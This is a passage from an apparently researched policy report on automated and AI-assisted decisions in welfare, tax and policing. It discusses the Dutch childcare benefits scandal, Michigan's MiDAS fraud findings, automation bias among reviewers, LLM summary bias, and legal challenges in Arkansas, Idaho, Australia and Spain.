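### How a small mistake became a ruinous debt

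A special team investigated organised fraud, usually by starting with a childcare provider and then examining the parents who used it. In 2014 the benefits office stopped payments to more than 200 parents who used one childminding agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly in this case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice. Later that year, the National Ombudsman concluded that the office's approach had been disproportionately harsh.

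The size of the demands ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office treated them as having no entitlement for that year. For example, a family might have €12,000 in childcare costs, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and be able to prove payment of only €1,500 of its €2,000 share. A proportional approach would reduce the benefit in line with the proven costs, to about €9,583, and the family would owe €417. The office would demand the whole €10,000. Over several years and several children, such debts became enormous. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, received a demand for €125,000, according to Van Nispen (2024), in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*.

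The office could also record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from the ordinary payment plan. It often did so without evidence of what the parent had intended.

Parents who objected waited months or years for an answer, and many never learned which document was missing. Some who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the parliamentary inquiry (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag), concluded that parents had stood no chance for years. According to a summary by Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the inquiry faulted the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority.

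### What the algorithm did, and what people did

The algorithm was discriminatory, but it probably started only a minority of the cases, although many accounts attribute the scandal to it. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 over six years. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Even if every selected parent was among them, most victims must have come to the office's attention in other ways, such as routine checks and investigations of childcare providers. Investigators sometimes looked up risk scores in those cases too.

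The model selected parents for checks in a way that disadvantaged non-Dutch parents. It did not set the amount of any debt or determine whether a parent had committed fraud.

The statute required parents to repay an entire overpayment, but it did not clearly require the benefits office to treat one unproven payment as the loss of a year's entitlement. The office chose that strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld it for years, until October 2019, when it allowed proportional amounts. The parliamentary committee found that the courts had helped sustain a very harsh practice that the law did not require. A later inquiry, summarised in the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to unjust treatment of citizens.

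Without the model, officials would have found cases through tips and queries, and the debts would have been just as large. The same flags would mostly have led to demands for a few hundred euros if the strict reading had not applied. A buyer of a fraud detection tool should therefore look at what happens to a person after a flag before comparing the accuracy of rival products. The model's data protection impact assessment might have prompted the office to consider this, but its managers did not adopt the assessment until March 2021, some eight years after the model came into use.

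### Compensation in 2026

The government resigned on 15 January 2021, the same day it sent parliament its reply, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), which came with a flat-rate compensation scheme.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Parents with greater losses can claim more. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, the state secretary told parliament in Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion was standard compensation to parents. The government expects the total to reach up to €11.6 billion.

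Courts have ordered the recovery body to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date in 14,083 of them. At the end of 2025 it had 8,703 objections outstanding. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but one of the compensation routes was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary who has to speed up the recovery work.

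The compensation process has also misclassified parents. A quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. At least 20,000 parents received compensation without being victims, according to insiders and internal memos described in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and that help for the real victims came later as a result. The ministry will not reclaim the money. If the figure is right, the scandal harmed closer to 24,000 families than 44,000, which is still far more than the risk model could have selected.

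The harm also reached children, some of whom the authorities placed in care. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) describes lasting damage to their relationships with their parents. In an interim judgment in November 2026, a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. According to *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026), the state could have foreseen that years of debt recovery would harm them.

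### Flags written in prose

A language model can raise suspicion about a person even when the government hasn't bought a fraud detection system. Suppose a claimant writes that her partner "left in the spring", and her landlord writes that the partner moved out on 2 June. A tool that summarises her file might produce the sentence "The claimant's account of the separation is inconsistent." Both she and the landlord may be honest, and the difference may not affect her benefit. But the official who reads the summary starts out doubting her truthfulness.

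That sentence is a fraud flag. Unlike the Dutch model, a summary has no scores, cut-off or scorecards that an investigator could seize and read. The agency will not know how often the tool describes people as inconsistent, whether it does so more for some groups, or how many of those people turned out to have done anything wrong. The base-rate arithmetic still applies. If the tool describes 5 per cent of honest claimants as inconsistent and few claimants are dishonest, most of the people it describes this way will be honest.

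Another risk is that a model told to write a letter alleging undeclared income will usually produce a competent, persuasive one even if the evidence is weak. The US tax agency's fraud pilot has this problem because its software would build a case for an employee to judge. The agency could instead ask the software for the evidence on both sides, including any innocent explanation that the file supports.

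The one advantage of a written summary over a score is that it can cite its evidence. Dutch officials saw only a score, without the reasons for it. With a good summary, an official can open the two documents it compares and dismiss the discrepancy in a minute. An agency should therefore have the tool quote the two passages side by side, with dates and page references, and leave out words such as "inconsistent" or "evasive". It should also log each discrepancy as a flag and record what the official concluded, so that after a few months it can calculate how many were worth raising.

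### Do summaries treat people differently?

In the most directly relevant experiment, *Evaluating gender bias*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics took real care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, then summarised both versions, as did two models from 2019 for comparison. Because only gender differed between the versions, a systematic difference between the summaries must come from how the model handles gender.

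The experiment produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person. Gemma showed larger gender differences than the 2019 models, while Llama 3 did not use different language for men and women, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma's summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and more often left out or softened similar needs in women. In one pair based on the same notes, one summary said an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, while the other described a woman as independent despite her limitations.

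The study's design is strong, and its use of real case notes makes it more convincing than the many bias tests that use invented profiles. It did not measure whether social workers would have arranged less care for the women, though that seems likely when councils allocate care according to need. The models are also old. Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. A buyer therefore can't infer from the results how a 2026 product behaves. But because two models of the same generation differed greatly on the same task, and a newer model can be worse than an older one, an agency has to test the version it plans to use.

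There is much less evidence on ethnicity and language in real public casework. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that several language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard American English, including in hypothetical criminal trials. Those models are even older, and a hypothetical trial is quite different from a benefits case.

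A claimant who writes in her second language, or speaks through an interpreter, is more likely to leave small contradictions in the file. A model that reports them accurately may still cast suspicion of fraud mainly on immigrants. Testing the model by swapping claimants' names would not reveal this, because the difference lies in the claimants' own words. A tester would need matched statements with the same facts, some written fluently and some written as a language learner would write them.

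### When risk scoring is worth having

The case for risk scoring starts with the shortage of inspectors. If the agency in the worked example can investigate 575 people, it will find about six fraudsters by picking at random from all claimants, and about 80 by picking at random from the flagged group. Only 14 per cent of flagged people are fraudsters, so a flag is far too weak to serve as proof, but it is very useful for deciding where to look. Better targeting can also spare honest people, since the agency can find the same amount of fraud with far fewer inquiries.

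Agencies without a model still choose whom to investigate, and their methods can be worse. The Dutch data protection authority could examine the risk model because eight scorecards had survived. It could not establish what staff had done with their nationality queries, because an official had deleted nearly all of them. An outsider can find and correct prejudice in a model if somebody keeps the records, but a caseworker's hunch usually leaves no record to examine.

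These arguments hold only if the flag leads to an inquiry and nothing else. Payments should continue while officials investigate, unless they have separate evidence of fraud. Officials should see the reasons for the flag and base any finding on evidence that would be convincing without the score. An agency should also delete flags that did not lead to a finding of fraud, so that they do not build up into a blacklist.

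The agency also has to check some unflagged claims at random. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants both make errors in 2 per cent of claims, and officials check 1,000 claims in the first group and 200 in the second. They will find about 20 errors in the first group and four in the second. If the developer then trains a new model on these results and counts every unchecked claim as correct, the first group will look five times as risky as the second. Random checks correct this bias, and they're the only way to learn how much fraud the system misses.

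Finally, software makes flags easy to produce, but people have to investigate them, and some governments are cutting staff. *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?* (Sinclair, 2026) reports that New Zealand announced in May 2026 that it would remove roughly 8,500 public-sector jobs and replace many of the roles with AI and automation. If a fair inquiry takes four hours, the 5,750 flags in the worked example need 23,000 hours, or about fourteen officials for a year. An agency with only three officials should raise the cut-off until the list is short enough for them to investigate.

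## Human review of automated outputs

Even if an agency has enough investigators to review the cases its software flags, they must be willing and able to disagree with the software. Agencies that buy AI usually promise that a person will check its output. This can mean that an official studies the case and may reach a different result, or that she signs whatever the software produces so that a human name appears on the decision.

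Five conditions separate a review from a signature:

1. The official has time to read the case itself as well as the draft or score.
2. She has information that the software did not select, such as the original documents or the claimant's own account.
3. She knows the law and the type of case well enough to notice a mistake.
4. She can reject the output on her own authority.
5. Rejecting it costs her nothing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a manager's approval, most people will agree.

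A signature needs none of these, yet it can satisfy a law that only forbids fully automated decisions.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud findings by computer alone and others with staff involved, then rechecked both sets. Its system, MiDAS, started in late 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and that the state's technology department said it could run without human intervention.

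In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the roles of the agency and its contractors. FAST Enterprises adapted its off-the-shelf software and coded the decision rules that the agency supplied. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped prepare the tender, managed the project and advised on fraud policy.

When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she did not reply, the system recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not determine intent, although intent separates fraud from a mistake. It then billed her for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times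 that amount, and could also seize her tax refunds and take money from her wages.

Many people never saw the questions. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She had little reason to look there, and admitted deleting the agency's emails. The agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to her old address. She accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly, but said it was a mistake. The state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

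Even the agency could not reliably tell whether a person had decided Mendyk's case. A state witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against her, but the computer record showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In April 2014 an administrative law judge attributed one fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, as Government Technology reports. The agency did not switch off automatic fraud findings until August 2015. By then some of the people it had falsely accused had faced criminal charges.

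### What the state found when it looked again

The first review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That widely quoted figure covers only part of the caseload, but the final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers every unappealed case from the period.

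| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after a computer flag | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed roughly 44,000 findings in all and began refunding more than $20.8 million. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not tried to cheat.

The lawsuits had mixed results. In one federal case, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. In Cahoo's case, the federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A separate class action in state court settled for $20 million in 2022.

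### Why the investigators missed so much

Investigators probably prevented many false findings, since the reversal rate in their cases was 44 per cent, about half the rate in the other cases. The comparison is imperfect because the cases that reached investigators may have differed from the rest. Even so, 44 per cent is a very poor result for a process that includes human review.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter in 72 per cent of the reversals counted partway through the review. An investigator who saw only the quarterly total could not have detected this mistake. Robodebt involved the same mistake with yearly pay.

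Investigators could also apply the same decision rules as the computer. If a rule treats an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, an investigator who confirms that nobody answered will also conclude that there was fraud.

CSG's advice would have weakened review further. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the consultancy recommended against full automation and wanted examiners to check the system's proposed decisions. But any examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences were so harsh, though that hesitation might have protected people.

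Since August 2015 only trained staff have made fraud findings, and state law now forbids basing them solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. The agency still made other errors. A 2023 audit found that it had undercalculated penalties and paid people who were dead or in prison, which its director blamed partly on staff shortages, turnover and a faulty computer system, according to WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024). Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022, after the surge in pandemic claims, about 800,000 fraud investigations were open and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. Honest claimants were among those waiting for money. Adding human review without enough reviewers can prevent false accusations but cause long delays.

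### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An agency can reduce the weak form by showing officials the evidence. The strong form is harder to fix, and may mean that staff don't feel free to disagree.

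Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for this and for automation bias by giving people predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not follow an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. In a second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination; if so, that alertness may fade.

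Selective adherence means that a reviewer can add her own bias to a system that had little of it. If she rejects doubtful flags against people she finds sympathetic and accepts them against everyone else, the final decisions will be less fair than the flags.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested a chatbot much closer to what agencies are buying. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. The questions were deliberately difficult and reflected errors common in real cases. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see the chatbot's suggestion with each question. They varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

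| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time without a suggestion, 73 per cent with a correct one and about 19 per cent with a wrong one. On easy questions, which about three-quarters of caseworkers could answer without a suggestion, a wrong one cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

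These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers answer correctly a share *u* of the time alone, *r* with a right suggestion and *w* with a wrong one. The chatbot then improves their answers when its own accuracy exceeds (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). Across the 35 questions, that threshold is about 36 per cent. For the easy questions it is a little over 80 per cent, but this estimate is loose because there were only four of them. A chatbot therefore helps most with the questions staff find hard, which are also those where they are least able to check its suggestions.

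The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its true accuracy, and those who had agreed with it more often before were more likely to agree again. They also ignored a lot of good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. Gosciak and colleagues consider this the larger problem as chatbots improve.

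The participants advise clients and do not decide claims. They were asked not to look anything up, and 37 per cent failed a demanding attention check. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers they could get from the models, so an average chatbot error might be easier to spot. Because nobody received wrong advice from a human colleague, the experiment cannot show whether caseworkers trust software more than people.

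Caseworkers may also use a chatbot much less in practice than in an experiment. In a 14-week pilot of a similar chatbot with 61 caseworkers, about 65 per cent of those with access used it, asking an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. These figures come from the chatbot's maker, in a report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*.

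### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose an official reviews 200 draft decisions a day and 2 per cent of them are wrong. If she catches half of the four wrong ones, two wrong decisions go out every day, or about 500 in a working year. She has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each draft in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so catching half may be optimistic.

If a reviewer checks *n* drafts, of which a share *e* are wrong, and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of wrong decisions is *ne*(1 − *c*). Better software lowers *e*, but *c* may fall too, because people who rarely find errors stop expecting them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect in 2005 by having people search for objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

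Suppose a new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, so that one of the 200 drafts is wrong, but the reviewer now catches 10 per cent of bad drafts instead of half. Wrong decisions fall from 2 a day to 0.9, a much smaller improvement than a buyer would expect from the vendor's figures. The remaining mistakes will probably also be harder to see. An official may notice a garbled name, but nothing on the page shows her that the draft left out a medical certificate.

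### Two generative systems with people in charge

Nevada's employment department has bought a Google tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. After a referee hears both sides, the tool uses the hearing record and the relevant law to draft a ruling, which the referee signs or rejects. The tool takes about five minutes and the project costs $2.6 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department has since rolled out the tool, and claimants cannot opt out, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in the same outlet.

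One great strength of Nevada's arrangement is that the referee has heard the witnesses, so she knows more about the case than what the software shows her. In a submission to the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2025), the state also argues that the tool will make rulings more consistent and leave referees more time for difficult legal questions.

The weak point of human review is the time it takes. The department expects review to take 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling without the tool takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore save no time on simple appeals. The savings must come from complex appeals, which take longest to check carefully. A department under pressure to show results will be tempted to shorten the review of these appeals, where it matters most.

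The contract requires nine out of ten drafts to be correct, as judged by state workers, although the department wants a somewhat higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the director says both faults are fixed. If one draft in ten is wrong and referees catch half of those, one ruling in twenty will be wrong. The 90 per cent standard doesn't measure how many of the wrong drafts referees catch.

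In Britain, the police did not know they were reviewing AI output. Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025, a Birmingham safety committee barred the Israeli club's fans, relying on an intelligence report by West Midlands Police (Gizmodo, *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report*). The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, an error generated by Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search, then apologised in January 2026, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database (2026).

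The invented match was only part of the case for the ban, so the committee might have barred the fans anyway. But anyone could have found the mistake in a minute by checking a list of fixtures. People reading a colleague's report assume the colleague looked up the facts. If the sentences Copilot wrote had been labelled as such, the next reader would have had a reason to check them. The force later suspended the tool, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

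### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer objections to a tool by promising that a human will make the final decision, then deploy it without fixing its faults. If the tool harms someone, the official who signed off on the decision is blamed.

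Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and get public approval of both before they start using it.

Michigan's experience supports much of Green's argument. A ban on findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies might not have stopped many of the roughly 9,900 false findings in which an investigator took part. But removing the investigators would have been worse. Green's argument is strongest as a rule about the burden of proof, under which an agency can't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured which errors that reviewer catches.

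### What a buyer can ask for

An agency can test its reviewers by mixing drafts that contain known mistakes in with the real ones and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. It then removes any they missed before anything reaches a claimant. The mistakes should resemble the tool's own, including omissions and citations of the wrong law. Gosciak and colleagues set a good example by taking their wrong suggestions from real language models and having experts choose among them. Their questions, published on Hugging Face as *SNAP scenarios*, are available to government agencies, but they cover only California's rules and will go out of date.

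A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 per cent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. An agency that plants two errors each working day among 200 drafts will have 100 results in ten weeks. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct drafts, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Planting errors makes them more common than usual, so reviewers may catch a somewhat smaller share in real work. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will focus on spotting the tests.

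Caseload limits depend on how long a careful check takes. If each draft takes 20 minutes, one official can review about 22 a day, so 200 drafts a day require about nine officials. The agency should include their salaries in the cost of the system when it decides whether to buy it. If the system saves money only when officials spend two minutes on each draft, the savings depend on officials approving drafts without checking them carefully.

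The vendor can help officials check a draft by showing the source passage and page beside each statement and listing the documents the draft did not use. It can also make rejecting a draft as quick as accepting it. Citations only help officials who have time to open them, so the software should also log whether officials open them. For a random sample of cases, the official could record her own decision before she sees the draft. Comparing the two would show how far the drafts are changing decisions.

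### Compared with officials working alone

Some would object that this standard is too high. Officials, including staff who answer tax questions, also make mistakes without software. In the Los Angeles experiment, even the worst group of chatbots, with a third or more of their suggestions wrong in most cases, raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49 to 57 per cent. An agency that refused such a tool until reviewers caught nearly every error would leave the public with worse advice.

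This reply is convincing for advice on difficult questions, but weaker for decisions that take money away or accuse someone, because an average can hide a change in who bears the errors. Suppose officials working alone get 10 per cent of claims wrong, wrongly paying 8 per cent and wrongly refusing 2 per cent. With the tool, they get only 6 per cent wrong but wrongly refuse 4 per cent, so twice as many people go without money they are owed.

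## Contestability through notice, reasons and appeal

When an agency wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant is often the only person with a reason to look for the mistake. Contestability is the claimant's practical ability to learn of the decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. It has six steps, and one missing step can make the others useless.

| Step | What happens without it |
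|---|---|
| Notice that the agency has made a decision, and how | She finds out when the money or help stops, perhaps after the deadline for appeal |
| Reasons specific to her | She has to guess which fact to dispute |
| Access to the evidence | She can't show that a score or a document is wrong |
| An independent decision-maker who can change the result | The agency repeats its first answer |
| No cut or debt recovery during the appeal | She goes without for months, even if she wins |
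| Correction for everyone hit by the same error | The agency refunds one person and keeps the others' money |

The tribunal rulings against Robodebt failed at the last step. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho experienced most of the other failures after software began setting the amount of home care they received.

### Arkansas: "the same services"

For about seventeen years, state nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours a week a disabled person received help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. In January 2016 the Department of Human Services gave this decision to an algorithm. A nurse still asked 286 questions, but the software placed the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours, and the nurse could not choose a different tier. By May 2016, 47 per cent of recipients had lost hours and 43 per cent had gained them, according to the claimants' filings in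 *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017).

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his weekly care cut from 56 hours to 32, and Louella Jones had hers cut from 40 to 19. Jones testified that she had to stay in soiled clothing and went without food because she could not prepare it herself.

The department had published the new rule in a 242-page packet, but its official notice of the change did not mention the algorithm. A month before the switch, it wrote to tell recipients that the programme was getting a new name and that "You will continue to receive the same services". A judge temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. The court agreed that the claimants would probably win on the lack of notice. It also held that they did not have to appeal within the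 agency first, because they would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

In May 2018 the judge barred the algorithm until the department had adopted it properly. The department obtained an emergency rule the same week, and the judge suspended the rule and found the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Officials complained that they could no longer enrol anyone or reassess the 8,800 people in the programme. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, replied that nurses could go back to making the decisions. An agency that keeps its old method usable can continue assessing people if a court bars its algorithm.

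Some of the cuts came from coding mistakes. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. A recipient could not have discovered this from a letter about her own case.

The department replaced the algorithm with a new assessment tool in 2019 but then failed at a different step, keeping benefits in place during appeals. Federal and state rules require it to give ten days' notice of a cut and, if the person appeals in time, to continue the benefit until after the hearing. It cut the care of three people who had appealed, and they went without it for two to three months. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), before the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, the department conceded this but called it a mistake. The claimants alleged that its computers applied every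 cut within ten days of the notice, and that at least 30 people who appealed in time had lost benefits until a lawyer stepped in.

The parties settled in 2023, so no court ruled on those allegations. The claimants' lawyers counted at least 18 warnings to the department about the problem between 2016 and 2019, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). The department paid $460,000 and agreed to change its notices and appeal procedures. An agency can test this step before launch by filing a dummy appeal and checking whether the payment continues.

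### Idaho's unexplained budgets

Idaho's software used a much simpler method to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. It started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on a form. One woman's budget began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

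Anyone could follow this arithmetic, but the state did not tell people why their budgets had fallen since the previous year. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected the state's third attempt at a proper notice. An assessor could tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities without writing down how she had verified it. The judge suggested separate boxes and a blank line for the explanation. He judged the notice by whether it gave the person enough detail to prepare a reply.

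The formula itself was unreliable. The state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build it. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Before the state abolished manual reconsideration, officials raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed. That was a clear warning, though it is not the formula's overall error rate, because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

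What remained was an appeal that few people could use:

- A manager could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and gave no reasons for refusing.
- At the next stage, a hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget.
- Much of a person's score came from a booklet of about 20 pages whose publisher held the copyright. People could look at their answers but could not copy them or use them at the hearing, although a few points could move a budget by thousands of dollars.
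- Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with an appeal. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage one alone.

The judge applied a test from the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of a further safeguard, and the cost to the government. He found that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The state had to define its standard, let people use the booklet in appeals, and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. To protect the publisher, he proposed disclosing only the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order.

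Sixteen people brought the case on behalf of everyone in the programme, and a federal appeals court had already upheld a freeze on budget cuts for the whole group, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) describes. This covered the two steps that individual appeals handle worst. Idaho settled in 2016 but still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the process, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state also considered another commercial tool, whose publisher does not let recipients see the manual. A second judge wrote that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports.

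### A tax letter that was not a decision

An appeal requires the agency to have made a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official keyed some details into a template, and the system produced and posted a letter that the official had not read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and refused to waive most of the interest.

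Pintarich lost his case in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). Two of the three judges accepted that the letter would naturally be read as a full settlement, but they held that a decision requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

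Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that this idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have considered whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the public would see the result as a decision. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

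The ruling put the whole risk on the person who had relied on an official letter, although it does seem odd that a stray sentence in a template should cost the public more than A$300,000. Generative drafting will make stray sentences more common. The ruling's reasoning might also apply to a refusal that no official had thought about, which would leave the claimant unsure whether there was anything to appeal. Parliament can prevent this by legislating that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own, as Australia did for business names. Without such a law, an agency should have an official read each letter before it goes out.

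### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on electricity. The supplier enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, the energy ministry's program, which returns a green or red flag without reasons. The supplier has to follow the flag. Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, believed that the program wrongly refused some widows, and in 2018 it requested the source code. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that refusal, citing copyright and security.

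The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) overturned those rulings almost seven years after the request. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned that access to any program's code makes its flaws more dangerous, so if this general risk justified secrecy, no code would ever be public. Outside scrutiny can also help find flaws early. Copyright exists largely to reward investment, which matters less when the state has created a program to carry out its own duties. The ministry could attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on. Because BOSCO gave no reasons, checking whether it followed the law meant examining the code.

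The ruling may help less with purchased software, since a vendor has a stronger claim to protect its investment than the ministry had.

### The presumption that computers work

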